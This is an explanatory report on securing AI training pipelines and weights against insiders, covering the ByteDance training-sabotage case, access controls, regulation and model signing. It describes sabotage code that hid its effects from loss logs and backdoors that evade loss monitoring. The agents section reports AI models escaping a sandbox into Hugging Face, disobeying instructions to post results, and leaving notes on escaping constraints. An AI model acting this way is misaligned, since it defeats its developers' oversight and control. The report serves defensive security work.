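In the best-known real case, ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) summarises the company's internal notice from that November. According to the notice, Tian was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and in June and July 2024 he wrote and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs. ByteDance informed his university and two industry anti-fraud associations.

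By then, much larger claims were circulating online. ByteDance confirmed the interference but said reports of 8,000 affected GPUs and losses of over ten million dollars were seriously exaggerated, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). English-language coverage such as Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024) said the case involved large language models, but the projects that Tian's former colleagues have since named generate images and video.

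ByteDance sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology, and a Beijing court accepted the case on 25 November 2024. Nine days later, an image-generation paper with Tian as first author won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. People inside ByteDance told 申妈的朋友圈 that he had repeatedly denied the attack and blamed another intern.

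Tian now admits that he interfered. In a podcast released on 12 October 2026, he said that another intern had been stopping colleagues' jobs, that managers did nothing about it, and that he responded in kind with a program that GPT wrote for him. He rejects the word "poisoning". On the same day, former colleagues published a much longer list of allegations. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) compares the two accounts, which also differ from ByteDance's:

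| | ByteDance's notice | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | June and July 2024 | About ten days | March to July 2024 |
| Interference | Wrote and altered code to attack training jobs | Stopped or froze jobs about five times | Repeatedly corrupted the training of two projects |
| Target | A research project | One intern's jobs | LlamaGen (images) and Goku (video) |
| Motive | Resource allocation | Anger at that intern's conduct | Dispute his account, since the first project used no more than 100 GPUs |

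The former colleagues' allegations are unproven. Some signed their names, and 凤凰网科技 checked the backgrounds of three. This supports the document's authenticity more than its accuracy. Neither ByteDance nor Tian had responded to the new claims when 凤凰网科技 published its article. 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compared all three accounts and found that many points remained in doubt.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected the 8 million yuan claim and the demand for an apology. Bloomberg, which saw the ruling, reported that he also forfeited his wages, while Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his wages plus legal costs. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. The ruling so far doesn't settle how long the interference lasted or what form it took.

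Such conduct can also lead to prison. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026) reports that in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, an engineer surnamed Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and had to pay his employer about 204,000 yuan. Banerjee and Aarne know of no US case that has tested whether the country's main computer crime statute covers employees who use their legitimate access to subvert a model.

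### Telling sabotage from a bug

If the former colleagues are right, a skilled team spent months mistaking sabotage for ordinary faults. Z Finance's *双面田柯宇* (2026), which relies mainly on their account, reports that LlamaGen's images turned to noise in March 2024 and that its lead researcher spent weeks adjusting the optimizer and checking the storage system. Training recovered after he downloaded a fresh copy of an outside model that the project used to process text, and locked the permissions on it. If a corrupted copy of that model was the cause, comparing its hash with the public version's would have revealed the problem in minutes.

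Goku's failures were harder to diagnose. One machine in a hundred would produce wild values, then pass every test when engineers isolated it. At first the runs stopped every two or three days, and later every two or three hours. Meta's Llama 3 run used about 16,000 GPUs. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, its failure rate implies that a hundred eight-GPU machines would stop about once every two and a half days without sabotage, so Goku's early failures would have looked normal. The later rate was about 25 times higher, which is good evidence that something was wrong, but a bad software update could also have caused the increase.

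Loss curves reveal damage better than they reveal hidden behaviour. If 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each go into a run of 5.5 trillion tokens, and the loss on them is 10 instead of the usual 2, the average loss over the run rises by less than one millionth. The loss on validation text that doesn't contain the trigger may not change measurably.

Slow sabotage is also hard to detect. A sudden jump in the loss stands out against earlier values, but if someone has been interfering since the start, those values already reflect the interference. Developers can compare the loss with a prediction from smaller runs, but a loss slightly higher than predicted has many innocent explanations, and the smaller runs may have used the same altered code.

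The logs may also be wrong, since the training program usually writes them. According to 虎嗅's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), Tian's former colleagues allege that altered code doubled the size of each training step while still logging normal values. They also say that he changed the shuffling so that nobody could replay a failure, and that he attended the meetings where the team discussed what to check next. A developer can detect a false loss log by calculating the loss of a saved checkpoint on a separate machine with clean code, but this would not expose a backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged.

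According to the colleagues, the breakthrough came on 30 July, when an engineer happened to find modified code in one machine's copy of PyTorch, a widely used training library. Login records showed that only Tian had used the machine apart from the people responsible for it, and the next day the team found what it took to be sabotage code in his personal directory. Login records and altered files show who had the opportunity and what changed, but intent is harder to prove, because a reversed sign or a faulty shuffle is a common honest mistake. Code that hides its own effect from the monitoring system is much harder to explain as a mistake.

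The same ambiguity affects backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme, found that models can develop exploitable triggers by themselves. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass because its training pictures usually show them together. Finding a trigger in a finished model therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it. To find out whether someone did, investigators need trustworthy records of the code and data used in the run.

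## Separating development areas and limiting who can write

Every kind of tampering described so far requires write access to something, such as a checkpoint, a dataset, the training code or a log. Developers can make tampering harder by giving fewer accounts write access and ensuring that nobody can use it without someone else finding out.

### Segregation and its areas

OWASP defines *segregation* as storing sensitive development data in separate areas with restricted access. The sensitive data include training and test data, model parameters and technical documentation. The developer can then protect each area according to what it holds and admit only people who work directly with its contents. OWASP gives five examples of areas for training data:

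- External: data from outside the company.
- Application development: engineers here build products around the model. They may need to look at real training data but not to change it.
- Data engineering: engineers collect and process the data.
- Training: engineers train the model on the processed data.
- Operation: the running system collects data, such as user ratings, for later training.

A separate training area lets a developer treat anything that arrives from other areas as untrusted. For example, OWASP suggests adding noise to training data so that hidden triggers stop working. An attacker who can edit the data afterwards could undo this protection, so the developer should add the noise and apply any filters inside the training area, where few people have write access.

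The definition covers weights, but the five examples concern the training data and omit the model registry. A developer would want to make the registry a separate area, since the people who train a model don't need to overwrite approved releases. RAND lists weak isolation, insiders and stolen credentials among the ways attackers gain the ability to manipulate models. It rates such manipulation as moderately difficult, with serious consequences.

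### Why the usual boundary is in the wrong place

In ordinary software, programmers test with made-up data, and real customer records are in production, the live system. Companies therefore guard production closely and give programmers more freedom elsewhere. AI development reverses this, because a model has to learn from real data. The sensitive material and the weights are in development from the start, and production only receives copies.

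Control 8.31 of ISO 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, covers the separation of development, test and production environments. It aims to protect production from development and testing, and advises against letting one person change both development and production without prior review. OWASP says the control only partly covers AI and recommends further divisions inside development, since some developers never work with the data.

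A company could follow control 8.31 exactly and still let every researcher overwrite every checkpoint of a model's weights. An altered checkpoint would then enter production through the proper release process.

### Permissions and approvals

*Least privilege* means that each account gets only the access its work requires. It mainly helps against intruders, who often start with whatever account they can steal. If only 20 of 500 employees can write to the checkpoint store, an intruder has to steal one of those 20 accounts or find a way to gain more permissions, whereas if all 500 can, any employee's account is enough. It helps much less against an insider whose job requires write access.

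OWASP recommends separate roles for writing, reviewing and deploying changes to material that shapes post-training, such as reward functions and human feedback. An engineer who adds a bias to the reward code then succeeds only if a reviewer misses it and a third person deploys it.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend requiring more than one person to authorize changes to datasets, updates to data filters and the deployment of new models. They also recommend an independent check before deployment that the model matches an authorized checkpoint. A log should record who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it should behave. Investigators could then compare the model's actual behaviour with the behaviour described in the log, which would help them investigate an approved fine-tune with an undisclosed aim.

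Requiring a second person's approval stops a lone insider or a single stolen account only if that person can judge the change. A careful reviewer may notice a reversed sign in code, but nobody can spot a backdoor by reading a 64-gigabyte file of weights, so the approver has to check where the file came from, for instance by comparing its hash with one recorded when training ended.

### Storage, logs and planted samples

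Write-once storage lets people add files but prevents anyone from changing or deleting them for a set period. An attacker therefore can't simply overwrite a file. They have to add a new one and get other systems to use it, and the original remains available for comparison. Write-once storage gives no protection if the file was already bad when someone saved it.

Banerjee and Aarne would ideally keep a snapshot from every training step, but they expect this to create major storage bottlenecks. For a model the size of the larger Olmo 3, saving a 448-gigabyte checkpoint after each of more than 600,000 updates would take roughly 300 petabytes. In practice, a developer would have to choose which snapshots to lock.

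Logs need similar protection, because an attacker who can edit them can hide an otherwise obvious change. The usual solution is to send entries immediately to a separate system that engineers can't edit. OWASP suggests monitoring for suspicious changes, such as ones outside office hours, although timing is a weaker signal where automated jobs run all night. A protected log also preserves any false entries written to it, as write-once storage would have done in the ByteDance case if the former colleagues' account is right.

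To protect data filters, Banerjee and Aarne suggest *canary testing*, in which the developer plants known malicious samples that a working filter should catch. If some get through, someone may have replaced or weakened the filter. If a weakened filter passes 5% of the samples that the original always caught, the chance that it catches all of 100 such samples is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the test would almost certainly reveal the change. But an insider could weaken the filter for one narrow kind of text that none of the samples resemble, so the people who maintain the filter shouldn't know what the samples are. The developer also has to remove any samples that get through before training starts.

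Banerjee and Aarne also propose dividing the filtering work between teams, so that no insider understands the whole pipeline. They acknowledge that the teams may build worse filters, and that the few people who do know the whole pipeline become more powerful.

*Confidential computing* runs a program in a protected area of a machine, where the hardware encrypts memory so that even the machine's administrator can't read it. OWASP recommends using it, where possible, to hide training data and weights from model engineers while the program is running. This makes the weights harder to steal and harder to edit in targeted ways. The Lazarus attack, for example, requires working out which neurons to change, which is difficult without examining the weights. Confidential computing doesn't prevent tampering with training, because altered training code still runs inside the protected area. It can also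 hinder honest engineers, who often need to look at the weights to find out why a run is failing.

### A worked example

Consider a developer with 64 accounts and these permissions:

| Accounts | Data | Training code and checkpoints | Registry | Application code | Serving machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineers (5) | write | none | none | none | none |
| Training engineers (20) | read | write | none | none | none |
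| AI coding agents (20) | read | write | none | none | none |
| Release managers (2) | none | read | write | none | none |
| Application engineers (10) | read | none | read | write | none |
| Serving operators (4) | none | none | read | read | write |
| Storage administrators (3) | write | write | write | write | none |

Suppose nobody reviews changes and people read the logs only after something goes wrong. Anyone using an account with write access to the data, the training area, the registry or the serving machines could then alter the deployed weights unnoticed. Every account except those of the ten application engineers has such access, so any one of 54 accounts would be enough.

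If a new rule requires a second person to confirm that each file matches the final checkpoint and approve it before it enters the registry, the two release managers can no longer act alone, but users of the other 52 accounts still can. Data engineers, training engineers and agents can tamper before the final checkpoint exists, and the approver will confirm that the tampered file matches. Serving operators can change the weights after release. Storage administrators can edit files without going through the approval software.

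Requiring approval at release removes only two of the 54 accounts here. If the developer also requires a second person to approve changes to data and training code, and lets only the approved training program write checkpoints, this removes the data engineers, training engineers and agents. Seven accounts remain: four serving operators and three storage administrators. Write-once storage that administrators can't unlock would prevent most tampering by the storage administrators. The serving operators are harder to exclude because they control the machines that hold the weights in memory, so detecting their tampering requires checks on the loaded weights.

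The count is correct only if the reviewer notices whatever is wrong, nobody holds two accounts, and no two people work together. If two engineers cooperate, or one steals a colleague's password, requiring approval from two accounts gives no protection. The ten application engineers can still alter the system prompt, though not the weights.

### Cases where write access was the weak point

In 2023, the company Lasso Security searched public code for Hugging Face access tokens, strings that let a program act as a particular account. It found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations. Of these tokens, 655 could write as well as read, and 77 could write to organisations' repositories, including those of Meta's Llama 2 and the open models BLOOM and Pythia. Lasso reported the problem and didn't alter any models. A program that only downloads a model doesn't need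 write access, so least privilege would have made many of these leaks much less dangerous.

Two incidents at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, involved the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok. In February 2025, users found that the prompt told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made the change without asking for approval. In May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in ordinary, unrelated conversations, so the public noticed quickly. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorization at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and had circumvented its review process. Evidently, the system let people skip the review. xAI promised to enforce it, publish its prompts and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

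The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face began in what OWASP would call the external data area. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing pipeline to run code on a machine. The intruder took control of the underlying node, collected cloud and cluster credentials, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Better segregation would have kept the intruder from reaching those credentials through a machine that processed untrusted files.

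According to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, OpenAI announced that its models had escaped an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into Hugging Face, which hosted the answers to the test.

Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models, datasets or hosted applications. It made a stronger claim about its own software packages and container images, which it said it had verified as clean. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company also found that no unauthorized code change had gone out through its software supply chain and that the machines it examined had made no database writes. Dubach points out that these findings don't show that the intruder lacked write access.

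The company's investigators had a good basis for their conclusion because they could trace the intruder's activity through a log of more than 17,000 actions, although some of that activity was a decoy. Checking every hosted model against a trusted hash would give stronger evidence that none had changed. After the intrusion, the company closed the two routes, rebuilt the affected machines, began replacing the credentials and tightened the rules on what its clusters would run.

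### AI agents and executives

An AI agent often works with the permissions of the engineer who starts it, which is why agents and engineers have identical rows in the table. Agents also do a growing share of the work. Transformer reports that Claude writes over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, and that the share of OpenAI's computing power used for writing internal code grew a hundredfold in six months.

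Insider security programmes often don't cover AI agents. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) notes that many US government policies define an insider as a person or as personnel, so the vetting and monitoring based on them may not apply to AI. It recommends testing models in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring fail. The memo is about government agencies, but AI developers have the same problem.

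Much of the evidence that agents would misuse such access comes from artificial tests, and Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that models may behave differently in real use. There have also been incidents inside companies. Transformer describes an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. It also cites a Reuters report that an internal OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could escape the company's constraints. Neither incident involved changing weights, but they show that developers can't rely on instructions alone to restrict agents and have to enforce the restrictions through permissions.

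*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* suggests that developers tell regulators, among other things, whether their models can run commands or change code, whether the models can extend their own access, and how much model-written code enters production without human review. If another AI system monitors the models, the developer should also report what fraction of known bad behaviour it catches and how often it raises false alarms.

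Two-person approval is also weaker if one copy of a model reviews another's work. A backdoor or secret loyalty in the weights would be in both copies, so the second might approve a harmful change that the first proposed. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that government employees have models from different developers check each other's work, and the same precaution makes sense here. Humans could review the work instead, but they may not be able to keep up with the volume of code that agents produce.

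Executives pose a different problem because they can change the rules. Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as examples of what can happen when powerful people face too little accountability. If a chief executive asks for an exception, an engineer whose approval is required may not feel free to refuse. It would help to require a second approval from someone who doesn't report to the executive, and to keep a copy of the logs outside the company's control. An executive could still order staff to build a new system without these protections, but more people would have to know about it.

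A lone administrator can hold similar power without being senior. Pistillo and colleagues mention Terry Childs, a network engineer who had legitimate administrative access to San Francisco's city network and denied others control over parts of it. A developer takes the same risk with its weights if only one person administers the storage.

### What standards and laws require

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) is the best-known security standard for AI developers. It defines five security levels by the attackers a developer should be able to withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the top-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Level 3 is the first to include insiders, along with cybercrime syndicates. The report is about theft, and Banerjee and Aarne say that no equivalent framework exists for integrity. Some of RAND's advice helps with both, such as keeping weights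 on a few well-monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Limiting how fast data can leave the network helps against theft but doesn't stop someone from changing a few neurons in the model.

RAND's more recent guidance, *Deploy*, covers integrity explicitly but briefly. It lists 19 controls for model weights, including role-based access, isolated storage, regular backups and a central inventory of production models. It links only four of them to model poisoning, two on encryption and two on verifying integrity. *Deploy* presents backups mainly as a defence against theft, although every extra copy could also be stolen. Backups are more useful for restoring the original weights after tampering.

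California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties" (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This clearly covers an insider who edits a checkpoint. Whether it covers one who alters training code is less clear, because the approved training process then writes the weights.

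The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, told Transformer that nothing requires companies' safety practices to meet any standard of quality. But a large developer must comply with its own framework, including any promise of two-person approval, and may not make materially false statements about its compliance.

The duty to report incidents is narrow. Unauthorized modification of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a developer that discovers a backdoor before anyone gets hurt would usually not have to report it. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. That provision might cover an AI agent that secretly altered its successor, but not a human who did the same. Transformer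 reports that even the Hugging Face breach may not have been reportable.

The EU regulates AI systems separately from the general-purpose models behind them. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as ones that screen job applicants, to be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their developers must also take measures to prevent and detect poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. An employee with legitimate access isn't obviously a third party, so the resilience requirement applies more clearly to intruders than to insiders.

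Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, and the security chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to provide it. Companies that sign the code should keep a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights. They should also run background checks on people who have, or could reasonably obtain, read or write access. *Risk Reporting* quotes the section on insider threats, which includes sabotage by the models themselves. The code is therefore more specific than SB 53 about what developers should do, but its overall aim is to prevent unauthorized access, release and theft. A developer could meet much of it without running any check that would detect an altered weight.

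### What developers say they do, and the cost to research

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it required two people to authorize access to model weights and limited how fast data could leave its systems. In 2024, OpenAI described an internal service that sends requests for sensitive resources, including weights, to designated approvers and can make access expire automatically. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends stricter RAND security levels for models with more dangerous capabilities. These are the companies' own descriptions, which focus on theft and don't give enough detail for an outsider to fill in a table like the one above.

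Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, quoted in *Risk Reporting*, says that defending against sophisticated insiders would take "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Such insiders include employees who work with a foreign intelligence service, and they are among the people most likely to have both a reason to plant a backdoor and the skill to hide it.

The main objection to stricter controls is that they slow research down. Banerjee and Aarne say that many of their own recommendations impose "significant productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them. Suppose that 20 engineers each make ten changes a day and that each review takes 15 minutes. Reviewing every change would take 50 hours a day, or two and a half hours per engineer, which few companies in a competitive industry would accept.

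One reply is that most changes don't need a review. Researchers can work freely in an experimental area, and a second person can review only the changes that affect a run intended for release. If one change in 20 needs review, the whole team spends a total of two and a half hours a day on reviews. Banerjee and Aarne also call for research into controls that are easier to work with. Some controls save time, since a reliable record of who changed what helps engineers find ordinary bugs. Companies also sometimes accept delays for safety. After the GitHub incident, OpenAI took the model offline until it had improved its safeguards, although an employee who welcomed the decision said it came "at expense to internal acceleration".

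The separation works only if nothing unreviewed passes from the experimental area into a release. This is difficult in post-training because the best checkpoint often comes from an experiment, and any tampering in it carries over into the release. The developer could repeat the successful run from approved code and data, but for a run like the 21-day extension behind Olmo 3.1 Think, this would mean paying for another three weeks of computing. Most developers would be tempted to keep the original checkpoint, and they would then need another way to verify how it was produced.

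## Hashes, signatures and provenance records for weight files

A developer that keeps a checkpoint from an experiment instead of repeating the run should at least be able to show that the right run produced the file and that nobody has changed it since. Software engineers do this for ordinary programs with hashes, signatures and provenance records (verifiable records of a file's origin and the steps that produced it). The same methods work for weights, although the files are much larger and the process that makes them is harder to record.

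### From files to a signed manifest

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 32-byte value. Nobody knows how to construct a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash without trying about 2²⁵⁶ candidates. An insider has a somewhat easier task, because they can prepare two files with the same hash, get the harmless one approved and install the harmful one later. Finding such a pair for SHA-256 would still take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Researchers have produced such pairs for two older functions, MD5 and SHA-1, so developers shouldn't rely on those.

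If the hash is stored on the same server as the weights, whoever can overwrite one can probably overwrite the other. A digital signature fixes this. The signer computes it from the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. An attacker who changes the file and its hash can't produce a valid signature without the private key.

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) explains how to apply this to a model. (CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry group whose contributors include Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic.) The procedure has four steps:

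1. The developer hashes every file in the model, including each shard of the weights.
2. A program lists the files and their hashes in a *manifest*. Besides the weights, this should cover the configuration, any code, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
3. The program puts the manifest into a standard form, so that the same contents always give the same bytes, and signs it.
4. Before loading the model, the receiving machine verifies the signature, confirms that it trusts the signer, recomputes the hashes and compares them with the manifest. If any of them differs, it refuses to load the model.

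CoSAI prefers one signed manifest to a separate signature for each file, partly because users would otherwise have to fetch and check many signatures. Separate signatures would also let an attacker combine genuine weights with a genuine tokenizer from a different version. The receiving machine should reject any model without a signature and any file the manifest doesn't list, since an attacker could otherwise delete the signature or add a file.

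Developers commonly sign a model's weights but not its templates and other supporting files, which people often edit after signing. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through those files that got past the signature check. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs would have prevented the attack, but the paper reports that open model hubs rarely do this, because they treat templates as code that anyone may adjust.

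### Hash trees

With a single hash for a large file, a machine that needs only part of the file has to read all of it to check the hash, and a mismatch doesn't show where the file changed. A *hash tree*, or Merkle tree, solves both problems.

Suppose a file has four pieces, A, B, C and D, with hashes a, b, c and d. The program hashes a and b together to get e, hashes c and d together to get f, and hashes e and f together to get the root. The developer signs only the root. A verifier can then check that piece C is genuine without seeing A, B or D. Someone supplies C along with d and e, and the verifier computes c from C, then f from c and d, then the root from e and f, and compares the result with the signed root.

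A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights takes up 140 GB. Splitting it into 1 MB pieces gives a hash tree with about 140,000 leaves. Each level halves the number of hashes, and 140,000 is between 2¹⁷ (131,072) and 2¹⁸ (262,144), so the tree has 18 levels above the leaves. Proving that one piece belongs to the file takes about 18 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 576 bytes.

A plain list of the 140,000 hashes would take only 4.5 MB, so a machine that loads the whole model gains little from the tree. The tree is more useful when many machines each load a different part, or when the developer wants to know what an attacker changed. An investigator can compare the suspect file's tree with the approved one, starting at the root and following the hashes that differ down to the altered pieces.

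Most operators could accept the time it takes to hash a large model when a server starts. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) estimates that checking 10,000 models of 50 GB each, one after another on ordinary processors, would take 50 to 100 hours, and uses this to argue for hashing on GPUs. But the estimate implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, at which one 140 GB model takes 50 to 100 seconds.

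Checkpoints are harder to sign because training produces so many. In *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024), Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues at Google recommend signing every checkpoint in long runs on shared machines, so that an attacker can't make an interrupted run resume from a corrupted file. But they left this feature off by default in their signing library because of the delay. At the speed above, the 448 GB checkpoint of a 32-billion-parameter model would take roughly three to five minutes to hash. If 100 machines each hashed their own shard, it would take two or three seconds, so developers could probably avoid most of the delay.

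### Three claims that people merge

A matching hash shows that a file's bytes are the same as those someone hashed earlier. A valid signature shows that whoever controlled a particular key approved the file. A provenance record is a claim that a particular process made the file from particular inputs. People often treat the three as one. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), for example, describes signing as confirmation that a model is "exactly what was intended by its creators". But if an insider alters the weights before the company signs them, the signature will be valid even though the company never intended the change.

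These three cases show how the claims come apart, assuming that the training system itself produces the provenance record and that nobody can forge it:

| What happened | Hash matches the signed manifest? | Signature on the manifest valid? | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A storage administrator edits the weights after release | No | Yes | Doesn't match the edited file |
| A release manager signs a model trained elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Missing |
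| A data engineer poisons a dataset before training | Yes | Yes | Present, and lists the poisoned dataset |

In the last case, no check fails, but if someone later discovers the poisoning, the developer can use the record to look up every model that used the dataset.

CoSAI adds claims about a model's properties, such as its score on a benchmark. A signed score shows who reported the result and for which file. Like the other signed claims, it is only as reliable as the person or system that made it. Under CoSAI's approach, users decide which identities to trust for which claims, and withdraw that trust if a claim proves false.

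### The OpenSSF specification and Sigstore

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has turned this procedure into a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of its software on 4 April 2025. The software includes a library and a command-line tool, and it can sign models of any format or size.

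OMS writes the manifest as an *in-toto statement*, a standard format that links a claim to the hashes of the files it concerns. It wraps the statement in an envelope that fixes which bytes the signer signs, then adds the material that verifiers need, such as certificates. The result is a separate file distributed with the model. CoSAI explains that putting signatures inside the weight files would have meant adapting every model format, including future ones.

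Developers can sign with an ordinary key pair, with certificates from a company's own authority, or with Sigstore, a free public service. Sigstore avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in through an identity provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new key to that identity for about ten minutes. The program signs the manifest, records the signature in a public log and discards the key. To verify the signature later, a user checks the certificate and the log entry, which shows the signer used the key while the certificate was valid.

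The log is a hash tree, and Sigstore should only add entries to it. Outsiders can check that each new version of the tree contains the previous one, so the operator can't quietly delete an entry. The log doesn't contain the model, but it reveals who signed something and when, so a company with a secret model may prefer to run a private copy of the service. The company should then regularly send the log's root hash to someone outside, since an insider who administers the log could otherwise rewrite it undetected.

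Users also have to specify whose signature they expect. Anyone with an email account can sign a model through Sigstore, so a system that accepted any valid signature would also accept an attacker's. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes a claimed identity and identity provider as inputs.

### SLSA, in-toto and Google's Binary Authorization

Google's approach to provenance grew out of its internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the software that runs programs across Google's data centres, and Binary Authorization controls which programs it may run. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, its policies require that more than one person has reviewed the code, that an approved and hardened system built the program, and that a tamper-evident record identifies the source code. The policies also prevent one person from changing a job's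 configuration alone. Google designed the system to protect against insiders and against outsiders who compromise an employee's workstation and use that employee's privileges.

In 2021, Google published a version for other organisations called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which OpenSSF now maintains. SLSA has three levels for building software. Level 1 requires a provenance record, which the person running the build could forge. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record. At level 3, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of build steps that users control. SLSA records use the in-toto format, as OMS does. The in-toto project also has tools that check a sequence of steps by comparing each step's output with the next step's input. In April 2025, in-toto reached "graduated" status, the highest maturity level at the Cloud Native Computing Foundation,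 the open-source organisation that hosts it.

A provenance record for a model might list the training settings, the service that ran the training, and the hashes of the starting checkpoint, datasets, code and resulting model. In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that Google was adopting signed records that tie each model to the *service account* that trained it, an account that belongs to an application rather than a person. They expected this to prevent an insider from overwriting a model undetected, because an insider who could write to the file still couldn't sign as the training service.

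Chaudhuri and colleagues also explain why models have trouble reaching the higher levels. A software build normally follows a fixed script and takes minutes, whereas training can run for weeks in improvised stages on specialised hardware. Some training libraries even let engineers add data or code to a run in progress. The paper describes three ways to record what went in:

- The libraries that read data and save checkpoints can log what they use, but some code may bypass them.
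- Engineers can extract the information from low-level logs of every file access, but matching those entries to particular datasets and models is often hard.
- A job can run in a sandbox that blocks everything except a declared list of inputs. This is the most complete method, but every team has to accept it.

If a provenance record identifies a dataset only by its location, an insider can change the contents without making the record wrong. Including a hash of the whole dataset prevents this. Hashing each example as well would let an investigator determine whether a particular document was in the dataset, but it would make the record much larger. Verifying that the training happened as recorded is harder and needs different methods.

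### How many developers use them

NVIDIA is the clearest example of adoption. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has carried an OMS signature. Besides NVIDIA, OpenSSF credits contributors to the standard from Google, HiddenLayer, Red Hat, Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft, but these companies don't necessarily sign their own models with it.

Useful records are much rarer on open hubs. Hugging Face has long let people sign their uploads with GPG, an older signing tool, but Chaudhuri and colleagues found that few did, probably because managing keys is laborious and easy to get wrong. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the metadata of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some of the rest may have had no base model, but nearly all must have had training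 data. Uploaders type in these tags themselves, so the tags are much weaker evidence than a signed record.

A publisher's signature alone doesn't establish where a model came from. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* studied NVIDIA's Nemotron family, some of which started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen models. NVIDIA documented this publicly, but a user who checked only that NVIDIA had signed the files wouldn't learn it. If someone had planted a backdoor in the Qwen weights and it survived NVIDIA's training, the signature would still verify on the files containing it.

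### Dishonest signers and stolen keys

Suppose a release manager trains a backdoored copy of a model and signs it. The signature will be valid, and a public log will only help identify the culprit afterwards. One remedy is to require signatures from two people. A better one is to have the training service sign each checkpoint when it writes it, using a key that no person can access. The release process then accepts only files that have this signature or a signed record linking them to such a checkpoint. The release manager can still sign the backdoored copy, but the release process will reject it because it has neither.

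CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could tamper with it between the end of training and publication. It also recommends a second signature at publication, to show that the model went through the approved release process. Neither signature can detect tampering that happened before the first one.

Investigators of the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network software, found that intruders had inserted malicious code while the company's own build system was compiling the software. SolarWinds then signed the result through its normal process. CoSAI cites the attack as a case in which attackers used a leaked signing key, but better protection of the key wouldn't have stopped it. A second build on a separate system could have exposed the tampering, because the two results would have differed. Repeating a build costs little for most software, but for a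 large model it means paying for the training twice.

Keys do get stolen, however, and a thief with a long-lived key can sign files until someone notices. The developer then has to revoke the key, which also casts doubt on genuine signatures unless a trusted timestamp shows that they predate the theft. Some companies keep keys in a hardware module that signs files and prevents the keys from being copied. An intruder who controls an authorised machine can still use the module to sign files.

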